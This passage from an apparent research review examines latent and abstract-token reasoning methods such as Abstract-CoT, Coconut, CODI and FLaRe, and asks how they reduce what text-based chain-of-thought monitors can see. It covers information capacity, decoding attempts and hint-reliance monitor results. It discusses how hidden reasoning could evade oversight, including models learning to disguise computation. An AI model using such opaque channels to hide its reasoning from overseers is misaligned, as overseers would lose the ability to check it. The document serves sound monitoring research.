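The researchers had trained the models to rely on hints, and the classifier learned from examples already labelled for that reliance. Nobody has comparable labelled examples of a frontier model secretly planning something. Ferreira and colleagues also found that detection got worse on unfamiliar common-sense questions.

Newer tools might convey more about an internal state than a single token can. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes two. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an internal state in a short English text and another to reconstruct the state from that text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about internal states. Brauer and colleagues suggest using autoencoders and trained classifiers to identify intermediate steps that no single token can name. However, a fluent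 description of an internal state would need checking in a way that a decoded token such as "77" does not.

The models in the dot experiments had no incentive to hide what they were computing. Training could perhaps teach a model to spread its computation more thinly over the dots or make it resemble harmless activity, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a better decoder could still read it. Their method also requires access to a model's full internal states, so outsiders can't run it on Claude, Gemini or GPT models. Only Anthropic could check whether the dots that help Opus 4.5 with arithmetic hold equally readable intermediate results.

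## Abstract Chain-of-Thought: a learned vocabulary without human meaning

A row of dots is the same whatever the model computes over it, so the dots can't carry a result from the upper layers back to the lower ones. If the model could choose among several meaningless tokens, its choice could carry a result. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes models trained at IBM Research to reason this way. The method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought (Abstract-CoT), replaces written reasoning with a short string of abstract tokens, which are new symbols with no assigned meaning.

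In the paper's example, a car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, waits 30 minutes and drives back at 80 km/h, and the trip takes four hours in total. A model with written reasoning sets up an equation for the distance and solves it in eight steps. The Abstract-CoT model writes 13 tokens with names such as C, AE and BB, then gives the same answer, 120 km.

### How the training works

Ramji and colleagues add 64 abstract tokens to a model's vocabulary, along with two control tokens that mark the start and end of the abstract string. Between these markers, software restricts the model to abstract tokens or the end marker, and it forces the end marker after 128 tokens. The new tokens start with random vectors, so the model has to learn how to use them. Training has three stages, and the first two run three times before the last one begins.

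1. **Bottleneck.** Each training example contains a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. An attention mask controls which positions can read which. The abstract tokens can read the question and the written solution, but the answer can read only the question and the abstract tokens. To predict the answer well, the model has to store useful parts of the solution at the abstract positions. In the first round the abstract string is random. In later rounds the model writes it after reading the solution.
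2. **Self-distillation.** In normal use there is no written solution to read. The model therefore writes an abstract string from the question alone, and then trains on that string followed by the correct answer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model samples several abstract strings for each question and follows each with an answer in ordinary text. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, scores the results from 0 to 10, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. The scoring criteria are helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety. None of them rewards abstract strings that people could interpret.

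Ramji and colleagues express the bottleneck as an inequality. Call the question X, the written solution C, the abstract tokens Z, the internal states at their positions H, and the answer Y. Then:

I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity contains about another, and the vertical bar means "given". Once the question and the abstract tokens are known, the answer can contain no more information about the written solution than the internal states at the abstract positions do, because the mask lets information from the solution reach the answer only through those states. A longer string of abstract tokens has more internal states, so it raises the limit.

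Both sides of the inequality take Z as known, so it limits what the model stores in the KV cache at the tokens' positions. It does not imply that the tokens spell out the solution. In the first round, when the string is random, all the help comes through the cache, much as it does with dots. The inequality also covers only the bottleneck stage. In normal use, the model has no solution to pass along and must work everything out from the question.

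### Accuracy and length

The table compares Abstract-CoT with the original models and with the same models trained first on written solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Brackets show the average number of tokens per response. AlpacaEval uses general requests and measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts, and its figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

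| Test | Model | Original | Written reasoning | Abstract-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 86.8 (1,278) | 95.0 (1,832) | 94.6 (167) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 82.4 (1,205) | 92.6 (1,671) | 90.8 (144) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 83.2 (1,087) | 91.2 (1,523) | 89.8 (141) |
| MATH-500 | Granite 4.0 Micro | 71.4 (1,043) | 73.8 (1,587) | 74.4 (153) |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen3-32B | 60.5 (361) | 65.2 (608) | 65.6 (229) |
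| AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B | 52.4 (322) | 58.4 (496) | 60.8 (225) |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B | 49.8 (298) | 57.1 (467) | 58.7 (213) |
| AlpacaEval | Granite 4.0 Micro | 29.1 (341) | 32.0 (418) | 33.5 (219) |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | 54.4 (598) | 60.9 (797) | 62.1 (180) |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 51.1 (527) | 58.1 (735) | 58.8 (171) |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 46.7 (482) | 53.4 (683) | 53.8 (169) |
| HotpotQA | Granite 4.0 Micro | 36.8 (498) | 42.8 (704) | 42.6 (172) |
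| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 44.9 (767) | 51.5 (1,382) | 50.5 (174) |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 (3,981) | 25.6 (9,343) | 24.4 (3,438) |

Abstract-CoT roughly matches written reasoning on every test while using far fewer tokens. Ramji and colleagues report up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. That maximum comes from Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, where written reasoning used 1,671 tokens and Abstract-CoT used 144, but both counts also include the answer.

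On AIME, the hardest mathematics test, the average response was 3,438 tokens long. At most 128 of those can be abstract, so the model wrote an average of more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text after the abstract string ended. Much of that text was presumably reasoning that a monitor could read, so the method hid least on the problems that needed the most steps.

The written reasoning in this comparison was also weak. Ramji and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' built-in thinking mode to keep the comparison controlled, and their best written-reasoning version of Qwen3-8B scored 25.6% on AIME 2025. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the same model had a baseline score of 62.5%. Nobody has shown that 128 abstract tokens can replace reasoning of that quality.

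Some of the token saving may not depend on abstract tokens. Ramji and colleagues also tried stepwise internalization, which gradually deletes a model's written steps during training. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 88.6% on MATH-500 with 169 tokens per response, while Abstract-CoT without reinforcement learning scored 88.0% with 173. Reinforcement learning added almost three points to Abstract-CoT's score, but it trained the answers as well as the abstract strings. Part of the gain could therefore come from better answers, and the study did not apply the same reinforcement learning to a model that answers directly for comparison.

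### Do the tokens carry content?

Ramji and colleagues shuffled Qwen3-8B's abstract tokens before it answered, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. Before reinforcement learning, shuffling had lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. The order of the tokens therefore affects the answer, and reinforcement learning increased this effect. Shuffling the steps of a written chain of thought lowered accuracy by 11 points.

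But a shuffled string is unlike anything the model saw in training, so it might disrupt the answer even if the original order didn't encode a series of steps. The shuffled score is three points lower than the 85.8% that Qwen3-8B reached after training to answer without reasoning, so shuffled tokens seem to do some harm beyond removing whatever help the original string gave.

Cutting the string off after 64 tokens lowered accuracy to 87.1%, and after 32 tokens to 84.6%. The later tokens seem to help, but they could be helping as dots do, by giving the model more positions at which to compute. The model still got 80.8% right with a written chain cut to 32 tokens. Qwen3-8B can apparently solve most of MATH-500 with almost no reasoning before the answer, so this test is an insensitive measure of what the reasoning contributes.

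After reinforcement learning, the token frequencies follow a power law, with a few tokens very common and most rare, as with words in a natural language. Ramji and colleagues think this suggests that the model reuses tokens for recurring concepts. However, reinforcement learning could produce a similar pattern by favouring whichever tokens happened to appear in successful attempts. When the researchers skipped the warm-up stages, the model still came to use several tokens often and others very rarely, yet it scored slightly worse on MATH-500 than the original model. The power law fit less closely in that case, but tokens can be used unevenly without carrying useful content.

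Varying the vocabulary size gives better evidence. With only one abstract token, a string can vary only in length. Scores on MATH-500, AlpacaEval and HotpotQA rose as the vocabulary grew from 1 token to 64, then levelled off or slipped. So having a choice of tokens helps, though perhaps partly because varied vectors are easier to train than a single repeated one, as Vennam and colleagues argued about pause tokens.

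A more direct test would give the model an intact abstract string from a different question, as Brauer and colleagues did with the cached contents of dots. The string would look normal but have the wrong content. Ramji and colleagues report no such test, and results elsewhere suggest that it could change the conclusion. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) examined four models that reason about images with latent tokens. For each model, at least one way of replacing the latent tokens with uninformative ones left accuracy about the same.

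### Six bits at a time

A token from a vocabulary of M tokens can carry at most log₂ M bits. For a vocabulary of 64 the limit is 6 bits, so a full string of 128 tokens carries at most 768 bits, the size of 96 characters of plain text at 8 bits each. The average is lower if some tokens are used more often than others. If the second most common token appeared half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, it would be about 4.9 bits per token.

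An internal vector can hold far more information than a token. A typical vector in a model like Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, although the model can use only part of that because of noise and redundancy. Converting the vector into a token discards most of its information, a loss that Quanta Magazine (2025) compares to digitizing a photograph. Coconut avoids this loss by feeding the vector itself back into the model.

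The six bits in each abstract token are enough for some long calculations. In He and colleagues' permutation task, the running result has 60 possible values, so one token could hold it, and 128 tokens would cover the longest series they tested. Repeatedly squaring a three-digit number would take two tokens per result, because two tokens have 64 × 64 possible values, which is more than 1,000. None of these results would appear in readable text, which is why Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts each abstract token as another forward pass of opaque computation. Nobody has tested Abstract-CoT on a task that needs a long series of exact steps, so it is unknown whether training teaches models to use the tokens this way.

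A vocabulary of 512 tokens raises the limit to 9 bits per token, but the scores were no better than with 64 tokens, so the vocabulary's capacity probably wasn't limiting accuracy.

When the model writes its answer, it can also read the keys and values that every layer stored in the KV cache, and these hold far more than six bits per abstract position. They allow more parallel computation but, as with dots, no extra serial depth. The cache adds no information beyond the question and the abstract string, because the model could rebuild it from them. The model can therefore add at most the string's 768 bits to what the question already determines.

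### Could anyone translate the strings?

The vocabulary has only 64 abstract tokens, but each token's effect may depend on the tokens around it and on the question. An overseer could list the ordinary words whose vectors are closest to each token's, or record which questions produce it, but these methods may not show how its effect changes with context. In a follow-up post, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo say that researchers can study the token vectors in isolation but that understanding them in context is still hard.

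Another approach is to find an English passage that produces the same internal activations as the abstract string. *reflections on neuralese* describes this idea for machine languages in general but lists it as insufficient. Abstract-CoT also has a length mismatch, since one abstract token might stand for several sentences or none.

Researchers could make a more promising start by training a translator on data from the training process. In the later bottleneck rounds, the model writes abstract strings with a written solution in context, which produces thousands of matched pairs. A translator trained on these pairs might be unreliable, though, because in normal use the model writes its strings without a solution in context, and reinforcement learning changes how it uses the tokens. Ramji and colleagues also present the model's ability to find routes that differ from the written solution as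 an advantage, so the translator could describe a familiar route that the model never took.

The method in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a decoder that learns to translate the model's reasoning tokens back into text. To make the tokens, the researchers turn written reasoning into an image, compress the image with a model made for reading documents, and assign each compressed piece to one of 10,000 discrete tokens. After the decoder is trained, a language model learns to produce the tokens in place of written steps.

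On MATH-500, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% with about 30 learned tokens, 69.4% with about 310 tokens of written reasoning, and 33.5% with neither. A two-billion-parameter model scored higher with the learned tokens (34.0%) than with written reasoning (29.2%).

The decoded text follows the arithmetic but gets details wrong. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoder gives the right total, 540, but in miles, and describes the three sprints together as "180 miles in a sprint". In another, it changes a worker's name from Eliza to Ethan. Chang and colleagues consider such errors inconsequential, which is fair when only the number matters, but a monitor checking who receives a payment would need the right name.

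Their reinforcement learning also rewards the model when a second language model can reach the correct answer from the decoded text. This encourages the first model to produce tokens that can be decoded, and accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 59.6% to 63.3% with the reward. But the second model is also given the question, so it may solve an easy problem even if the decoded text is a poor translation. The reward also doesn't measure whether the decoded steps are the ones the first model used.

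### Mixing learned tokens with readable text

Some methods replace only part of the written reasoning. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu et al., 2025) compressed the start of the reasoning, replacing each run of 16 text tokens with one of 1,024 learned tokens, and left the rest in words. The compressed part ended at a randomly chosen point, at most 256 text tokens in. A chain whose first 32 tokens were compressed would begin with two learned tokens and continue in English.

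An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on such mixtures averaged 37.9% across seven mathematics tests, compared with 33.4% for one trained on fully written reasoning. Across three model sizes, responses were 17% shorter on average. When Su and colleagues replaced all of the written reasoning, the eight-billion-parameter model's average fell to 15.0%. They suggest that the words left in the mixtures help the model connect the new tokens with language it already knows. Abstract-CoT can do without those words, perhaps because its bottleneck and repeated self-distillation also help the model make that connection.

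A monitor could still read most of a *Token Assorted* chain, but it would miss the opening, where a model often chooses its approach. Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns and propose their decoder as a remedy. But each learned token carries at most 10 bits and stands for 16 tokens of text, so the decoder must infer much of the wording from the question, which it also receives. It may therefore produce a plausible opening even when the learned tokens encode little of it.

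Newer methods scatter the hidden parts through the text. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a car that has travelled for 6 hours at 80 miles per hour and must cover 1,000 miles in total. The written steps are 80 × 6 = 480, 1000 − 480 = 520 and 520 / 80 = 6.5. With each square marking a latent step, the mixed version is:

□ × 6 □ □ − 480 □ □ 6.5

A reader who has the question can fill in these gaps, but might not be able to if the problem can be solved in several ways. With a three-billion-parameter model, this method produced reasoning about a third as long as fully written reasoning and scored 2.4 points lower.

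*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) lets an agent alternate between text and internal vectors, and shows each vector as the ordinary token closest to it. In the published examples, the resulting pseudo-text fits the surrounding words and tool calls, but the closest token can omit other information in the vector.

### What a text monitor loses

One of Ramji and colleagues' examples shows the kind of information that disappears. The question gives a triangle ABC with sides a = 13, b = 14 and c = 15, and asks for its area and the altitude from corner A to side b. By the usual convention, side b ends at corner A, so that altitude would be zero. The written reasoning identifies this contradiction and treats b as the side opposite A, and the answer that follows states this interpretation. The Abstract-CoT answer describes the opposite side as "length 14" and gives an altitude of 12, without mentioning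 the contradiction.

This is a single, harmless example, and a different abstract string might have led to a franker answer. But overseers often need to see the assumptions that a model never states. With Abstract-CoT, a monitor that reads only text has to rely on final answers and actions. When Guan and colleagues limited monitors in that way, the monitors did substantially worse in almost every setting.

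Developers might be able to monitor abstract strings without translating them. They could collect strings from cases in which a model is known to have misbehaved, and train a classifier to recognise similar ones. The strings are short and made of discrete symbols, so software can easily store, count and compare them. The classifier would need labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and developers might have to retrain it whenever further reinforcement learning changed how the model used its tokens.

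Nobody appears to have tested any monitor on Abstract-CoT. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge in their post that they cannot yet monitor it in terms people can understand. The closest experiment is by Ferreira and colleagues, who studied reasoning in internal vectors rather than abstract tokens. On arithmetic, monitors that read written reasoning detected reliance on a hint better than monitors that saw only a latent model's answer. Overall, the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. If the same is true of abstract tokens, a developer could use the model's internals to recover some of what the text no longer shows, but a customer who sees only the output could not.

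Ramji and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that written reasoning isn't reliably faithful, so it offers legibility more than insight. Users could choose abstract tokens to save compute and written reasoning when they need to read it. But Guan and colleagues stress that written reasoning can help a monitor without being fully faithful. Users would also have to know in advance which tasks will need checking. If a model misbehaved in a routine task while using abstract tokens, there would be no written reasoning to review.

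## Coconut and reasoning in continuous vectors

An abstract token carries only a few bits from one forward pass to the next. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) avoided that limit with Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Coconut feeds the last layer's output vector directly into the first layer at the next position.

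A special token after the question switches the model into this latent mode. After a fixed number of vectors, another special token switches it back, and the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

These vectors return results from the upper layers to the lower ones, which dots do not do. GPT-2, the small model that Hao and colleagues used, has 12 layers. With six vectors, it can run about seven forward passes in a row, or 84 layers, before it writes a word. Coconut therefore adds serial depth that readers of the text cannot see.

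### Replacing written steps one at a time

Nobody knows what the right vector for a reasoning step looks like, so a model can't learn Coconut by copying examples. Hao and colleagues instead started with written solutions and removed the steps gradually. Suppose a crossword takes 10 minutes and a sudoku takes 5, and the question is how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. With two vectors (shown as squares) for each removed step, the training examples change like this:

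| Stage | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30; 5 × 8 = 40; 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 1 | □□ 5 × 8 = 40; 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 2 | □□□□ 30 + 40 = 70 |
| 3 | □□□□□□ |

The training loss covers only the text that remains. The first two vectors don't have to encode "30", as long as they help the model predict what follows. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the model may find better representations than human language offers. It also means the training objective doesn't reward vectors that people can read.

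The table gives the main results as the percentage of questions answered correctly. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles about invented categories ("every bompus is a wumpus"), in which the model has to follow a chain of such statements. ProsQA has more chains that don't lead to the answer.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
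| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without gradual removal | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Gradual removal, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

On GSM8K, Coconut scored twice as high as direct answering but almost nine points below written reasoning. It used about 8 tokens per problem, compared with 25 for written reasoning. Coconut beat written reasoning on the logic puzzles, but pause tokens trained on the same schedule did too, so the schedule probably explains the gain. Feeding the vectors back made a clear difference only on GSM8K, where Coconut scored ten points higher than those pause tokens.

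### CODI and Soft Thinking

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does not use the gradual schedule. It trains one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with vectors. An extra term in the training loss pulls the model's internal state just before the answer in the vector version closer to its state at the same point in the written version.

CODI, another method for reasoning in continuous vectors, did much better than Coconut on arithmetic word problems. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) compared both methods with written reasoning on the GSM8K benchmark. With GPT-2, CODI scored 42.2%, written reasoning 41.6% and Coconut 33.1%. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 56.0%, 59.4% and 35.7%, in the same order.

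Soft Thinking needs no training. If a model gives "so" a probability of 70% and "then" 30%, the method gives the model a 70/30 mixture of their embeddings as its next input instead of picking one word. *Soft Thinking* (2025) reports higher accuracy with shorter reasoning on mathematics and coding, and suggests that the mixtures let a model explore several lines of reasoning at once.

Later work found little sign of this. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) replaced individual mixtures in QwQ-32B with the most probable token in each. The model's internal states hardly changed (average cosine similarity 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). Where a mixture did contain real uncertainty, it was often about punctuation or prepositions. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) also found that models rely mainly on the most probable token in each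 mixture. A monitor that recorded that token at every step would therefore capture something close to an ordinary chain of thought.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

Coconut and CODI replace words with vectors. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the words and fed the vectors back alongside them. Their model's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, while the last layer's vector has 1,536 numbers. At each step, the next input is:

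(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the last layer's vector from the previous position, e is the embedding of the token the model has just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The written token controls how much of each part of the vector is passed on.

During ordinary training, a transformer processes all positions of a text at once. Feedback would prevent this, because each position would have to wait for the one before it. Wang and colleagues avoid this wait by running the whole text through the model two or three times, with each later run using the vectors from the previous one. They do this only in the last quarter of pretraining.

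They trained one-billion-parameter models on up to 400 billion tokens, a far larger training run than Coconut's. The table compares their strongest version with standard models, all after instruction tuning. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, on which a model gets three attempts.

| Test | Standard, 400B tokens | Standard, 1T tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice |
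|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

Turning feedback on raises scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points and adds less than 1% to the computation per token. Training this version took about 1.5 times as much compute as training a standard model on the same data, so the extra compute may explain part of its advantage over the model trained on 400 billion tokens.

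The model still writes a chain of thought, but some of its reasoning can now happen outside the text. Before instruction tuning, it often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on than with it off. This is consistent with the vectors carrying steps that the model no longer had to write. The difference shrank after instruction tuning, perhaps because the model was then imitating solutions written by ordinary models. Wang and colleagues warn that their method makes chains of thought harder to monitor.

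One of their tests suggests that the model made little use of this freedom. They tried to rebuild its KV cache from the finished text, without the vectors. Three passes over the text recovered the cache to within about 1.2% and predicted the same next token 99.9% of the time. Three passes allow only three sequential runs through the layers, however long the text is, so they should have failed if the model had carried a long unwritten calculation from vector to vector. However, the test covered only four solutions to mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to use this freedom more.

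### How close vectors come to written reasoning

The best recent result for reasoning entirely in vectors comes from FLaRe, described in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*. Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) first trained an encoder to compress a written solution into eight vectors. They then trained a second model to refine random noise, over several steps, into eight such vectors for a new question. This second model also reads the finished vectors and writes the answer.

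| Method (GSM8K) | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Coconut | 36.1 | 45.3 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 59.5 |
| FLaRe | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Written reasoning | 62.5 | 72.4 |

Ouali and colleagues report that FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. The 97% figure comes from a separate speed test. Using the scores in the table, the ratio is 95% for the smaller model and 90% for the larger one. FLaRe's training data also included extra solutions and questions.

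All these methods still do worse than written reasoning on school arithmetic in models with a billion or more parameters. The written reasoning in these comparisons is also very short, only a few bare equations, or about 30 tokens. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens on hard problems, and none of these studies replaces a chain of that length with vectors.

### Readable numbers

Vectors trained on arithmetic often contain the expected numbers. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's vectors for the crossword problem, they found 30, 40 and 70, in that order.

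In a larger test, a program searched the ten most likely tokens at each vector for a complete correct solution. It found one for 93% of correctly answered problems in the GPT-2 version of Coconut, and for 65% to 71% in the Llama version and both CODI models. In these searches, the program could take starting numbers from the question. When it couldn't, the rate fell to 65% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and to between 8% and 17% for the others, which mostly stored results and not the numbers that went into them. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five chances each, so the program wasn't just finding patterns in noise.

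This search requires knowing the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built a method that starts from the decoded numbers. It proposes a calculation that could have produced each number, changes one of the inputs in the question, and checks whether the decoded number changes as predicted. If a vector decodes to 30 and the proposed calculation is 10 × 3, then changing the 3 to a 4 should turn the 30 into 40. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the method found a complete chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The 460 test problems were chosen to suit the method, so no number was repeated and each fit in a single token.

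Neither method proves that the model used the numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite stronger evidence from Cywiński and colleagues, who studied CODI on three-step problems in 2025. The third and fifth vectors held the two intermediate results, and swapping vectors between problems confirmed that the model's accuracy depended on them. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) argues that, in models with up to eight billion parameters, such vectors represent meaningful steps that researchers can steer.

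This regular pattern does not hold on longer problems. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) gave CODI sequences in which each value depends on the one before, much like the repeated squaring example. The intermediate values were decodable on short sequences, but on longer ones the middle values were missing and the model seemed to take shortcuts to the answer.

### Parallel search or a shortcut

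Hao and colleagues had a more ambitious explanation for Coconut's success on ProsQA. A written step commits the model to one path, but a vector could represent several, so the model could explore them in parallel and drop the bad ones later. In their main example, when they made the model continue in words after one vector, it spread its probability over four categories, with 33% on the most likely. After two vectors, it put 87% on a category on a different path from the earlier top category.

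Coconut doesn't need the vectors to solve ProsQA puzzles. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed them from four fine-tuned Coconut models, and accuracy fell by at most one point. The logit lens showed the final answer dominating from the start of latent reasoning, whereas a model with written reasoning moved along the path one category at a time. They conclude that Coconut finds the answer in a single forward pass and then copies it from vector to vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also found that the answer appeared early, and think Hao and colleagues mistook a model settling on its answer for a search narrowing its options.

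Small models trained on the puzzle from scratch do search in parallel. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a two-layer model that scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them. The vectors gave most weight to the correct next category but kept some on the alternatives. The researchers suspect that ordinary pretraining discourages parallel search because it teaches a model to commit to one token in its last layers.

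Shortcuts may also explain part of the gains on arithmetic. With Llama, CODI's published GSM8K score was 24.7 points higher than that of a separate model trained to answer directly, but that model had not been trained on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, following Cywiński and colleagues, trained each of their models to answer in all three ways, directly, with vectors and with written steps. In these models, using vectors instead of answering directly changed GSM8K accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 points, depending on the method and the base model. Written steps were more accurate than vectors in every case, by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Much of CODI's advantage therefore seems to come from training on written solutions, although training one model for three modes may also have weakened its latent mode.

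Ouali and colleagues tested more directly whether answers depend on the vectors. They changed one number in a question, took the model's reasoning for the changed version, and inserted it into the original question. Models with written reasoning then gave the answer to the changed version 97% of the time, compared with 32% for CODI and 7% for Coconut. FLaRe's rate after its full training was 37%, but it rose to 76% on pairs where FLaRe had originally answered both versions correctly. The low rates are therefore partly due to bad reasoning about the changed question, and not only to answers that don't depend on the vectors.

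*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that patterns researchers had taken as signs of latent reasoning also appeared in models with no feedback between positions, and even in untrained models.

### When a vector cannot be decoded

If the logit lens shows nothing sensible at a vector, the model may not be using the vector, or the vector may hold something that doesn't resemble any token. Removing or swapping the vector can distinguish these cases. On the logic puzzles, the lens shows no intermediate steps and removing the vectors makes almost no difference, so they contribute almost no reasoning.

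Those models still worked out the answer while processing the question, and a monitor that reads text would see none of that reasoning. But the reasoning had to fit into one forward pass, as in an ordinary model that answers immediately, and the extra serial depth available to these models would matter to overseers only if the models used it.

The Llama version of Coconut is harder to interpret. On arithmetic, the share of correct answers for which Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a chain was up to 49 percentage points lower than for the GPT-2 version, yet stopping the Llama version's latent reasoning early did change its answers. The model might store its steps in a form that the lens doesn't detect, or do most of its computation while processing the question. The 7% result in the swapping test and the small difference between the model's latent and direct modes both suggest the second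 explanation.

Researchers may be able to identify the vectors that influence the answer without interpreting them. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that vectors with little influence often stay nearly the same from step to step, while influential ones change in a more structured way. The absence of a readable chain can also be a useful sign that an answer may be wrong. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's program found a correct solution in only 24% to 36% of the problems the model answered wrongly, and they suggest that the model tends to err when it skips a step.

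The worry is that a vector could affect the answer without anyone being able to read it. Current models may produce few such vectors because they learned from written solutions, which probably keeps their vectors close to words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may work less well on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining. The full-bandwidth transformer learns to use its vectors during pretraining, and Wang and colleagues examined the contents of its internal states on artificial sequences only.

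### Detecting reliance on a hint

A monitor may not need to decode the vectors. Ferreira and colleagues used their hint test to compare models that reason in words with models that reason in vectors.

A model counted as relying on a hint if adding the hint changed its answer to the hinted one. The hints were always correct, so a monitor had to judge whether the model would have reached the same answer without the hint. If the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have succeeded just by checking whether the answer matched, because a model rarely arrives at a particular wrong answer by itself.

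All four types of model came from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered directly, one wrote its reasoning, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT, a version of CODI with an added decoder that learns to turn each vector back into the written step it replaces. Without hints, the direct-answer model scored 25.5% on GSM8K, the written-reasoning model 61.9%, CODI 55.5% and SIM-CoT 56.1%. Hints initially disrupted the two latent models, so Ferreira and colleagues trained all four to use them. After this training, each scored above 93% when given a correct hint. The team also saved versions from earlier in the training, which relied on hints less.

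The monitors fell into three groups:

- **Text monitors** read what the model wrote. One was an off-the-shelf language model, and the others were language models trained on labelled examples.
- **Verbalizer monitors** read text decoded from the vectors, using either the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. They also trained on labelled examples.
- **Activation monitors** were classifiers trained on the model's internal states, usually at the answer.

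The scores below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a monitor rates a random case of reliance as more suspicious than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitors were trained on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, then tested on those datasets and on a new one of each kind. The scores for the original datasets are calculated from the reported averages and changes, so they may be off by 0.01.

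| Model | Monitor sees | Arithmetic | New arithmetic | Common sense | New common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Direct answer | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
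| CODI | Logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoder text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, the score of an overseer who can read only the model's output drops from 0.92 to 0.81 when the reasoning moves into vectors. Access to the vectors or other internal states recovers most of the loss. Written arithmetic helps the overseer because the answer disagreed with the last calculated number in 79% of cases of reliance and in only 4% of other cases.

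On common-sense questions, written reasoning gave the monitor no advantage. The chosen answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of cases with reliance and 7% of cases without it. When Ferreira and colleagues created mismatches by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. Decoding the vectors didn't help either, because SIM-CoT's decoder produced the same uninformative pattern, beginning with "People", for every vector.

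Ferreira and colleagues conclude from these results that latent reasoning isn't necessarily less monitorable.

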